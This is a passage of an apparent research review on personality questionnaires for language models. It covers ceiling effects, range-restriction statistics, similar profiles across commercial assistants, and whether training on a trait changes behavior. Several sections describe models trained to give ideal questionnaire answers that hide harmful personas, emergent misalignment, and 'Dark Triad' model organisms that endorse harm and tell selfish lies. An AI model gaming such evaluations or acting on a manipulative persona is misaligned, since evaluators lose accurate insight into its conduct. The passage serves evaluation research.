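Measures tied to a particular behavior have more predictive validity to lose. Questions about confidence correlated .53 with the honesty task across separate conversations, and measured behavior was the best predictor, even when it came from other models. Specificity alone isn't enough, since Contreras's items were about things assistants really do and still predicted almost nothing across models. Specific questions are also easy to train on. A developer who reads "I intend to flip cards carefully" can see which answer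 is wanted and which task will be used to check it.

Trait scores can also detect personas, and they could lose this validity. A company that builds on someone else's model, or an attacker, can use a system prompt to make the model careless or callous. Questionnaires easily detect such a persona, and in tests by Fitz and colleagues, the persona substantially lowered safety scores. If a developer trained the model to give ideal questionnaire answers under every prompt, the questionnaire would no longer detect the persona, but the persona could still affect everything else the model did.

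## Ceiling effects and restricted range in the scores of aligned models

If a developer trains a model to give ideal questionnaire answers under every prompt, the model's scores will be near the top of each scale. If several developers do this, their models will all get about the same scores, so the scores can't predict much.

Scores can bunch together because of a ceiling effect, where the models differ but the questionnaire can't measure the difference. Suppose one model deceives users in one conversation out of 20 and another in one out of 10,000. Both answer "Very Accurate" to an item such as "Tell the truth" and score 5 out of 5, because the scale has no higher answer for the more honest model. Scores can also bunch together because of range restriction, where the models vary little in the trait itself. If both models deceive users in about one conversation out of 1,000, even a perfect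 questionnaire would give them the same score.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and two language models rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent a fictional person was on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings clustered at the bottom of the scale, a floor effect that causes the same problems as a ceiling effect.

| Respondents | Lowest rating on all four items (%) | Standard deviation |
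|---|---|---|
| 199 people | 28.1 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o, 210 responses | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 210 responses | 99.5 | 0.02 |

More than a quarter of the people had the lowest possible score, but the human ratings still varied widely. GPT-4o seldom had the lowest score, yet its ratings had less than a quarter of the human spread. Some of that gap is expected because one model answering 210 times should vary less than 199 different people. Claude's answers had no variation from which to calculate Cronbach's alpha.

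*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of models' ratings of their own work, links bunched scores to poor prediction. Models rated their confidence at the maximum of 10 in 37.3 percent of cases, while their effort ratings reached the end of the scale in only 6.0 percent. Confidence predicted performance better on tasks where the ratings varied more (rank correlation of .32 across tasks). The paper attributes this to the ceiling, but it could also arise because some tasks mix very easy and very hard questions, which would both spread out the ratings and make successes easier to predict.

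### How much a narrow range lowers a correlation

Let r be the correlation between score and conduct before the range narrows, and let u be the new standard deviation of the scores divided by the old one. The correlation afterward is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

To see where this comes from, we can measure score and conduct in units that give each a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting line then has a slope of r, so the score accounts for r² of the variance in conduct and other influences account for the remaining 1 − r². If the standard deviation of scores shrinks to u and nothing else changes, the score's part falls to r²u² and the other influences still contribute 1 − r². The new correlation is ru divided by the new standard deviation of conduct, √(r²u² + 1 − r²).

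Suppose that r is .40 and that the spread of scores falls to 40 percent of what it was:

r′ = (.40 × .40) / √(1 − .16 + .0256) = .16/.93 = .17.

A one-point difference in score still predicts the same difference in conduct, but the link is much harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 47 models before the range of scores narrowed and about 263 afterward. Contreras compared 25 models, and Meyer and colleagues compared 56.

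### When a correction can recover the lost correlation

The formula also works in reverse, with 1/u in place of u, which turns .17 back into .40. Employers need this correction because they have test scores for every applicant but performance ratings only for the people they hired. A regulator would be in the same position if it gave every model an honesty questionnaire but tested the conduct of only those above a minimum score. It could use the correction to estimate how well the questionnaire predicts conduct across all the models. The estimate is sound if the relationship between score and conduct is a straight line with the same scatter at every score, and if the regulator selected models by that score and knows the spread of scores before selection.

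The standard correction for range restriction assumes that selection narrowed the range of scores without changing the models. Training does change them, so the relationship between score and conduct may not hold afterward. In an earlier worked case, training closed half of each model's shortfall in the trait, and the correlation fell from .41 to .16. The variance of the scores halved, so u, the ratio of the restricted to the unrestricted standard deviation, was .71. The correction raises .16 only to .22 because training reduced the variance in the trait but not in response bias or noise, which now account for a larger share of the variance in scores.

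The error can also go the other way. Suppose that training inflated the scores until they no longer reflected the trait at all, and cut their spread to 40 percent of what it was. The true correlation would then be zero, but with 25 models, chance would produce a correlation of .17 or more about one time in five. An evaluator who applied the correction to a correlation of .17 would get .40 and conclude that the questionnaire had lost no predictive validity.

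Even where correcting for range restriction is legitimate, it magnifies sampling error. With 25 models, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of .17 runs from −.24 to .53 before correction and from −.52 to .84 after it.

### Training and the spread of one model's answers

Han and colleagues compared six small open models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered the Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires from the behavioral experiment, again under 27 combinations of settings. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly.

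The sizes of these shifts are less clear. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to predict from the trait scores whether a model was tuned. Their openness coefficient of 1.48 means that the odds that a model was tuned were about 4.4 times as high when its openness score was one standard deviation higher, with the other traits held constant. They describe the coefficient as a rise of about 1.5 standard deviations, but it doesn't measure how far openness scores rose.

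Tuning also made the answers less variable, but the paper gives different figures for the drop. The introduction reports drops of 40.0 percent for the Big Five and 45.1 percent for self-regulation, without naming the measure of spread. A figure caption reports drops of 60 to 66 percent in the median absolute deviation, the median distance of scores from their median. Both sets of figures can be right if the introduction uses a different measure, because the median absolute deviation ignores how far out the most extreme scores lie. In an invented example, a model scores 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 on five runs before tuning and 3.4, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.6 afterward. The median absolute deviation falls by 60 percent, from .50 to .20, but the standard deviation falls by only 43 percent, from .71 to .40.

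Han and colleagues present both figures as evidence of stability under repeated prompting, which is different from models becoming more alike. Steadier answers reduce the noise in each model's score, making models easier to compare. In the worked example, cutting the standard deviation of the noise by 40 percent would raise the correlation between score and conduct from .41 to .43. Agreeableness, which rose with tuning, did not become significantly steadier.

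The steadier answers are more of a problem for within-model prediction. Han and colleagues tested such prediction only on tuned models, and for some models and traits the scores may have varied too little to show a link.

At least in similar experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, the models' behavior varied enough for task-specific questions to predict it. A narrow range of behavior therefore can't explain why Big Five scores failed to predict it in those experiments, although a narrow range of Big Five scores might.

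### How little models differ from one another

In the largest comparison between models, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items of five questionnaires suited language models. The original human items did not, but versions adapted for models did, so unsuitable items are less likely to explain the results.

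Only 3 percent of the variance in scores lay between models, and the other 97 percent lay within them. Models could still be ranked if the variation within them were random noise that averages out, because the mean of 100 scores per model would then have a reliability of 3/(3 + .97), or about .76. But the ranking would reflect very small differences, and according to Meyer and colleagues, such differences are mostly response bias.

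The 3 percent also isn't enough to conclude that training narrowed the range, because base models might differ from one another just as little. Calculating u requires measuring the spread both before and after training.

Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the Big Five traits correlated with one another at .92 or higher. Two traits that correlate at .92 share about 85 percent of their variance, so a model's scores on these four provide roughly as much information as one score. Job applicants who describe an ideal employee show a weaker version of this pattern. Something similar may happen in models, since comparisons of base and tuned versions suggested that training moves scores toward socially desirable traits. Contreras's questionnaire also produced a broad "good assistant" trait that drew on 11 of the 12 kinds of behavior the questionnaire covered.

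This merging could matter as much for safety as the narrow range does. A regulator who sees high scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness might count them as two reassuring results when they are nearly the same result.

### Scores on a scenario test

Models that describe themselves in similar ways may still make different choices. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, a test in which models choose a response to each of 8,000 everyday situations. The researchers used GPT-4 and a large database of commonsense situations to expand 71 items from a Big Five questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad into detailed scenarios. Each scenario has four possible answers, two typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a model that chose at random would get about 50.

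Lee and colleagues compared five tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude, with four pretrained ones. They also tracked Llama 2 7B through instruction tuning and then preference tuning, a form of learning from feedback. The table shows each group's average scores and how many points Llama 2's scores changed at each stage.

| Trait | Pretrained models | Tuned models | Llama 2, instruction tuning | Llama 2, preference tuning |
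|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 66.7 | 78.3 | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 81.7 | 91.0 | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Openness | 67.8 | 56.3 | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Extraversion | 46.9 | 32.8 | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Dark Triad (average) | 27.0 | 9.3 | −41.0 | −0.2 |

The tuned models' Dark Triad scores are close to the floor, and their conscientiousness scores are within ten points of the ceiling. Their agreeableness scores still have room to rise, with GPT-4 at 86 and Claude at 87. The models' answers to narcissism questions also depended little on the situation. Lee and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each description of narcissistic behavior, and the models chose the same kind of answer in all five 61 percent of the time. For agreeableness, they usually chose one kind of answer in three scenarios and the other kind in two.

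Tuned models scored lower on openness in TRAIT but higher in the comparison by Han and colleagues. The two groups of models in TRAIT were not matched pairs, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because openness also fell when Llama 2 went through instruction tuning. The tests also measure different things, and a tuned model might describe itself as curious but still recommend the familiar option when someone asks for advice. A claim that training raises or lowers a trait therefore has to specify the test.

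Instruction tuning accounted for nearly all of the change in Llama 2's trait scores, but preference tuning could still move scores in other models. Lee and colleagues checked how often each set of training data showed high and low levels of each trait. The instruction data leaned in the same direction as the change in score for seven of the eight traits, while the preference data was almost evenly balanced. A developer whose raters consistently preferred agreeable answers could get a very different result.

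Some of the change may also come from the model learning to answer the questions instead of responding at random. Lee and colleagues report that Llama 2's Dark Triad scores fell by an average of 81 percent. That drop was 41 points, which implies a starting score of about 50, the score random answers would produce. The base model may therefore have had no stable tendency for training to remove.

### Whether bunched scores are a success

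A developer could reply that good training should make scores cluster. If every model were equally honest, honesty scores would not help customers choose between them, but customers would have no reason to mind.

To tell whether this has happened, an evaluator has to measure the models' conduct separately. If the scores are nearly the same and conduct is uniformly good, the developer is right. If conduct still varies, the questionnaire is too coarse to detect the differences. The conduct test also has to be hard enough to separate well-behaved models, because a test that every model passes easily would make a coarse questionnaire look accurate.

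Models' behavior still differs in at least one relevant way, since the raters in Contreras's study could see which models were more guarded. The models' own guardedness scores didn't reflect these differences. A ceiling can't explain this, because no model gave the same answer to any item every time. Extending a scale's range therefore won't be enough to make it valid.

Models that look alike on average can also differ greatly in their rare failures. A model that deceives users in one conversation out of 1,000 and another that does so in one out of 10,000 are both honest in at least 99.9 percent of conversations. The difference is easy to miss on a five-point scale, but over a million conversations the first model would deceive 1,000 users and the second 100.

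An evaluator can check for a ceiling more directly by giving the questionnaire to models whose differences are already known. The prompts that Serapio-García and colleagues used to set a trait to one of nine levels would work for this. If levels four and five get different scores but levels eight and nine get the same score, the scale reaches its maximum before the trait does. TRAIT passes an easier version of this check. Tuned models scored 79.8 on average when a prompt told them to be highly psychopathic, so the test can register obvious psychopathy. This result doesn't show whether TRAIT can distinguish two unprompted models near the floor, which would be more useful to know for safety.

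### Harder items

Test designers usually deal with a ceiling by adding harder items. In a simple version of item response theory, the statistical framework behind many modern tests, the probability that a respondent gives the high-scoring answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the respondent's trait level and b is the difficulty of the item. Suppose that two models have trait levels of 3 and 4. On an easy item with a difficulty of 0, they give the high-scoring answer 95 and 98 percent of the time. On an item with a difficulty of 3, they do so 50 and 73 percent of the time. An evaluator would need about 570 answers from each model to detect the difference reliably with easy items, but only about 66 with hard ones.

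Adding harder items reduces ceiling effects well in mathematics, where a harder question requires more skill. On a questionnaire, a model can agree with "I would never mislead anyone, whatever the cost" as easily as with "Tell the truth", even though the first is worded more extremely. A scenario can be harder in a more useful sense if the honest answer means disappointing the user or failing at the task.

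### Items that trade one virtue against another

Another remedy is to make respondents choose between two good qualities. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a Big Five questionnaire of this kind. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the social desirability of 98 IPIP statements from 1 to 9. They then formed 30 pairs of statements about different traits whose ratings differed by at most .18. Respondents mark which statement describes them better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale.

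A wish to look good has little effect on such a choice. If L and R are the appeal of the left and right statements, the answer depends on R − L. Adding the same amount d to both changes nothing:

(R + d) − (L + d) = R − L.

Okada and colleagues tested nine models, each playing 50 invented people with known trait levels. The models answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, telling them to make a good impression consistently moved scores far toward the desirable end. The matched pairs substantially reduced this shift, and the scores still largely recovered the personalities the models were playing, although the balance between these two results varied by model.

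If every choice on such a questionnaire gave one point to one trait, each respondent would get 30 points in total, so a model high on every trait could look the same as one low on every trait. Okada and colleagues avoided this by using item response theory to estimate trait levels from the pattern of choices.

The experiment's results on inflated answers are encouraging, but the models were playing assigned characters, so it doesn't establish that unprompted assistants would score differently from one another on the new scale, or that their scores would predict conduct. Okada and colleagues do cite earlier work in which forced-choice questionnaires distinguished between models better than rating scales did.

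Researchers can also build trade-offs into scenarios. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put models in situations where two values conflict and counted which values their responses expressed. In the scenarios that divided the models most, Claude models consistently favored ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most strongly. Counts from such divisive scenarios don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, but they suggest that models with similar scores for general virtue can still have different priorities.

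*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how language models prioritize goals such as being informative and being kind. The estimated priorities shifted predictably when a prompt told a model to favor one goal. In open models trained on feedback, the priorities shifted most early in that training. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method. Some differences between models may therefore survive tuning and show up when a test forces a choice between goals.

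A model can't get a perfect score on these items by endorsing every virtue, since more weight on kindness leaves less for candor. But developers can still train models toward a balance they prefer. If most prefer the same one, scores will bunch together again, this time away from the ends of the scale.

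## Similar personality profiles across commercial assistants

If most developers want the same balance of traits, their assistants may end up with similar personality profiles. "Similar" can mean that assistants get similar trait scores, that they write similar answers to ordinary requests, or that they act alike in situations where someone could get hurt. Researchers have measured these separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, two assistants that both answer "oak" when a user asks for a tree may still differ in how readily they deceive that user.

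### Similar scores, but recognizable models

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The questionnaires measured the Big Five, moral values, thinking style, utilitarian judgment, willingness to excuse wrongdoing, support for some groups dominating others, and sadistic impulses.

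The models had broadly similar profiles. Most scored high on openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and low on dominance, excuses for wrongdoing and sadism. On those four Big Five traits, their scores were generally higher and closer together than those of about 600,000 people who took the same questionnaire.

The models still differed on 19 of the 20 dimensions. Kimi-K2 scored highest on dominance. The two Claude models had nearly the same profile, while the two Gemini models had clearly different ones. Given a set of answers, a classifier identified the model that wrote them about 84 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. It was right up to 78 percent of the time when trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other.

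This is compatible with Zierahn and colleagues' finding that only 3 percent of the variance in scores lies between models, because a classifier can combine small differences across 157 items. Shao and colleagues also repeated the same prompt, which keeps each model's answers steady.

A model can be recognized partly by the items it leaves unanswered, which have little to do with personality. Shao and colleagues submitted each item up to five times if a model didn't give a usable answer. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38 percent of items unanswered, compared with 2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The pattern of unanswered items was enough to identify the model 67 to 78 percent of the time. The profiles are reliable in the psychological sense of being consistent, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish when the profiles predict behavior.

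### Similar answers to open-ended questions

The best-known evidence that models write alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. For answers to the same request, the average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

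These figures look less dramatic against a fairer baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers, so their study can't show whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

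*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking for single words. It gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. When asked for a tree, models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time, and when they could pick any word, they answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

The census also compares the models with people, though imperfectly, because the human data are lists that American undergraduates wrote around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 shared categories. Only 31 percent of the students named oak first when listing trees. Counting each model's most common answer once, the models' choices were about as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

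This is good evidence that models make similar choices when nothing is at stake. As Parikh notes, the census doesn't cover tone or behavior over longer conversations, and it gives no evidence about whether models cheat or deceive.

### Similar advice on personal dilemmas

Advice is closer to conduct that could affect someone. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research, turned questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into statements about the advice a model gives. Each statement then became up to 16 dilemmas between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. For each of 2,262 dilemmas, ten people chose the action they thought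 better, and 25 models each gave advice 20 times.

Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models and calculated the share that recommended the action more popular among the models. This share never averaged below 83 percent, even for dilemmas that split people evenly.

The 83 percent agreement is well above the roughly 62 percent that ten models would reach on average if each flipped a coin. That baseline is higher than 50 percent because ten flips usually don't split evenly. At 83 percent agreement, two of these assistants picked at random would give the same advice at least 69 percent of the time, so a user who asks another assistant for a second opinion will often get the same advice.

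The models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. All 25 placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in dilemmas where people disagreed. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably predict advice that fit it, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

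These models therefore had similar scores and gave similar advice, but the scores gave the wrong impression of the advice. However, the prompt forced a choice by limiting answers to two sentences and prohibiting models from recommending both actions, whereas models usually hedge without such instructions. The dilemmas also concern social life, and none of them tests whether a model would deceive someone or break rules when acting as an agent.

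### Different choices when values conflict

Models from different developers diverge much more when a request sets two values against each other. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* compares 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 such requests. For each request, another model wrote a scale of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and placed the 12 actual responses on it. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000, about a quarter of the total.

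Some of the differences concern safety. On the most divisive requests, OpenAI's o3 refused outright much more often than other models, while Claude models tended to explain a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied less than 10 percent of the time. When an undecided voter asked for a one-sided recommendation, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, and both answers were far from those of most other models. When asked for a meme to attract teenagers to vaping, some models refused and others wrote a message about quitting.

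Some of this conduct comes from filters outside the model. Claude 4 Opus refused far more requests about biology than about other topics because Anthropic runs it behind a separate filter for biological risks. The refused requests included a harmless one for a study plan in synthetic biology. A questionnaire doesn't trigger a filter that only reacts to dangerous topics, so two assistants could have identical profiles and still treat the same request differently.

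These results are compatible with the agreement on personal dilemmas. Developers write their own rules about politics, weapons and other sensitive subjects, but they have less reason to tell a model whether to confront a gossiping colleague. How much models differ also depends on the behavior, as Blandfort and Pawar's estimates of the model-specific share showed.

### Whether training for the same traits causes the likeness

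Commercial assistants may have similar profiles because their developers all train for the same traits. If so, base models should differ from one another more than the assistants built from them. The profiles should also converge most during the stages of training that reward preferred behavior, and models trained for other purposes should match the shared profile less closely.

The census supports the last of these predictions, at least for word choice. Parikh scored models in bits, where each extra bit means that a model's answers are on average half as common among the other models' answers. Models tuned by hobbyists or for role-play averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for those from the leading American labs. Training can also move a model away from the consensus. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model but scored 1.61 and 3.23, so v3.2's answers were about a third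 as common. Much of the gap closed when Parikh set the sampling temperature to zero, which suggests that v3.2 differs mostly because it chooses more randomly.

The timing fits less well. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of training. The base model's answers matched the most common answer across the 105 models 23 percent of the time. This share rose to 54 percent after instruction tuning and 58 percent after training on preferences, and was 57 percent after reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning also produced the largest increase in two smaller models. Part of the increase from instruction tuning comes simply from the model learning to answer the question.

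Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the tendency to converge already exists in base models. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. This taught the model how to format a metaphor, and it then favored a single image for four of five new topics. Adding one metaphor with the model's favorite image for a topic to the training data raised that image to between 48 and 92 percent of its answers. The model picked up an implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, only after five to seven copies were added.

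Fortier and colleagues also got base models to converge without further training by starting the text with "Sure! Happy to help." The table shows each base model's most frequent image and how often it appeared.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
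| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

All three models preferred the same image for doubt and for language, which suggests that they learned it from similar text. For nostalgia, each had its own favorite, so a model can repeat itself without resembling others. The census also suggests a shared starting point. Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to the roughly six most popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the overall favorite first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent by chance. Word frequency alone doesn't explain this, since the favorite was the most frequent word in only 14 of 96 categories.

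Another possible cause is training on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggested this, along with shared data pipelines, but did not test it. Parikh found one hint in OLMo's instruction data, where a simulated random-word tool returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. The base model never picked it in 199 attempts, while the instruction-tuned version picked it 14 percent of the time. But the word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, and the connection may be a coincidence.

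Models may also get similar scores because they share habits in answering questionnaires, even if their traits differ. Agreement bias can't explain the whole profile that Shao and colleagues found. Every item about excusing wrongdoing describes an excuse, so a model that agreed with everything would score high, but most models scored low. A habit of choosing the most respectable answer would fit the profile much better.

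This doesn't establish why assistants have similar trait scores, because a preference for oaks and rivers isn't a personality trait. The most direct evidence on traits is still that instruction tuning raised Llama 2's agreeableness and conscientiousness scores and lowered its Dark Triad scores. If other developers' training does the same, it probably accounts for part of the shared profile. The size of that part is unknown because Shao and colleagues tested only finished assistants.

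### Choosing between assistants with the same profile

A customer who compares assistants needs to know which of them behaves better. If score and conduct both follow bell curves and correlate at r (with conduct scored so that higher is better), the chance that the higher-scoring of two models is also the better behaved is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. At r = .41, the starting value in the worked example, this is 63 percent. At .09, the average correlation between Contreras's questionnaire and people's ratings, it is 53 percent. If all assistants have the same profile, it is 50 percent, however much their conduct differs.

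Models with similar profiles can also share a fault that the profiles don't show. A customer who saw 25 low impulsiveness scores might conclude that none of the models had a problem with impulsive advice. Comparing the models with each other would not reveal the mistake, because nearly all of them leaned the same way. Taubenfeld and colleagues detected the problem by measuring the advice itself.

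Profiles that can't be used to rank assistants may still help auditors recognize them. An auditor who gave an assistant the same questionnaire every month could notice that a company had replaced the model behind its service, without knowing whether the new model was safer.

### Why 25 models can count as fewer

Biologists have a similar problem when they compare species. Related species share much of their evolutionary history, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) describes how the effective sample size can be smaller than the number of species, and in extreme cases as small as one.

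The loss is easy to calculate for a user who asks several assistants for advice. If any two of n assistants have answers that correlate at c, their combined advice is worth about as much as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent advisers. In the dilemmas that split people evenly, two assistants gave the same advice about 69 percent of the time. This corresponds to a correlation of about .37 if the two actions are equally common overall. Ten assistants are then worth 10/(1 + 9 × .37), or about 2.3 independent advisers.

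For a researcher testing whether scores predict conduct across models, a likeness that all models share equally does little harm, because it shifts every model by the same amount and leaves the differences intact. The problem is similarity within groups, such as several models from one developer. Suppose that each developer contributes m models, that the scores of two models from the same developer correlate at a, and that their conduct correlates at b. The effective sample is then roughly

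n / [1 + (m − 1)ab].

With 25 models from five developers, a = .8 and b = .6, the effective sample size is 25/(1 + 4 × .48), or about 9. A correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant with 25 independent models, but .67 with nine. The effective sample would fall to five if each developer's models were exact copies of one another, and would stay at 25 if their conduct were unrelated (b = 0).

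Models from the same developer resemble each other. For 56 of the 93 models in the census, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family. About 43 would be expected from the models' general tendency to give unusual answers. But a shared family name is not a reliable sign of similarity, as the two Gemini models in the study by Shao and colleagues show.

A researcher can reduce the problem by testing one model per developer. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose their ten models from ten different series for this reason, and got similar results with eight models from eight developers. This excludes models that are obviously related, but models from different companies may still share a base model or have been trained on the same system's outputs, and developers often don't disclose this.

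## Whether training on a trait changes the score or the disposition

When a developer trains a model on a trait and its trait score rises, the model may behave differently, or it may only answer the test differently. In the worked example, score gains of the same size raised the correlation between score and conduct to .65 if the disposition had also changed, and cut it to .27 if only the score had. Several research groups have trained models on traits or values and measured how far the effects reached.

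### Three outcomes and four tests

Training on a trait may change only the score, so that the model gives better answers in the format it practiced but otherwise behaves as before. At the other extreme, training fully changes the disposition, and the model acts differently wherever the trait matters, including in situations unlike any in its training.

Training can also change the disposition partially. A model might become slightly more honest everywhere, or much more honest in conversation and no more honest when it writes code. Both changes could produce the same average score over a set of tests, but the uneven one is more dangerous for a developer who tests only conversations.

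Four kinds of test help distinguish these outcomes. The easiest to pass uses unseen items. If a model trained on one honesty questionnaire also scores higher on another, it hasn't just memorized answers, but it may only have learned how honest people fill in questionnaires. A test in a new format is harder, such as an ordinary user's question with no hint that anyone is measuring honesty. A task that requires the model to act, such as reporting that its program failed, is harder still. Finally, an evaluator can train the model further on something else and see whether the change lasts. This tests how durable the change is, but not how broad, since a model could also retain memorized questionnaire answers.

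### Why the effects might spread, and why they might not

In the best-known case of training that spread beyond its target, models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers called this emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a team at Imperial College London got the same effect, at higher rates, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

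One explanation is that a model infers a character from the examples it is trained on. Its pretraining text comes from many kinds of people, so it has learned which behaviors tend to go together. As a simplification, suppose a model treats its answers as coming from either an honest character or a manipulative one, and the honest one is nine times as likely at first. The manipulative character agrees with "It is wise to flatter important people" 80 percent of the time, and the honest one 20 percent. Each training example that agrees with such an item multiplies the odds of the manipulative character by four. After five examples, those odds have gone from 1:9 to 1,024:9, a probability of about 99 percent, and the model may start to manipulate people in situations that the examples never mentioned.

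But the same answers fit another character equally well, one that describes itself as manipulative on questionnaires and behaves normally otherwise. Adding questionnaire items can't rule this character out, because both characters would answer them the same way. Whether the model adopts the second character depends on how natural a split between self-description and behavior is after pretraining, and on whether the training includes anything besides questionnaires.

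A split like this is easier if the model can recognize questionnaire items, and models do this well. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether a given item measured a given trait or value. The models' F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, averaged between .69 and .83 on four standard questionnaires, but only .09 on realistic user questions paired with possible replies.

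### Training on 36 questionnaire items

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on questionnaires for the Dark Triad traits. Each example presented a statement and trained the model to answer "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever scored higher on the trait. The Machiavellianism set had 36 items, the narcissism set 40 and the psychopathy set up to 64, and a combined set included them all. Half of the target answers in each set were "strongly disagree", so a model could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

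The researchers then gave the models the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training sets and is scored here from 1 to 5. They also tested the models on moral dilemmas and on six situations in which a model could lie to another player about money. The table shows average results before training and after each kind of training.

| Measure | Before | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Combined |
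|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism score | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy score | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Harm endorsed when it serves no greater good (%) | 22.3 | 54.0 | 40.3 | 50.2 | 44.3 |
| Harm endorsed for a greater good (%) | 49.6 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Selfish lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |

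The effects of training appeared on unseen items and in a new format, and they were not specific to the trained trait. Models trained on narcissism or psychopathy items still scored highest on Machiavellianism. One would expect this if the models inferred a generally unpleasant character from the examples.

The choices were closer to the training than they appear. Many of the items concern lying and cheating, and in training the models learned to agree with "I would cheat if there was a low chance of getting caught." The training files also contained a system prompt that told the model it would emulate behavior associated with specific traits, so the researchers had partly instructed the models to behave this way.

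Damage to the models may also explain some of the changes. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models became generally less usable and worse at following instructions. A model that picked between two options at random would, on average, endorse half of the harmful actions and tell 1.5 lies out of three, and several of the trained models ended up close to those figures. But random answers can't explain why endorsement rose from 50 percent to about 70 in the dilemmas where harm serves a greater good, so at least part of the change in the models' choices seems real.

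### Training toward benign answers

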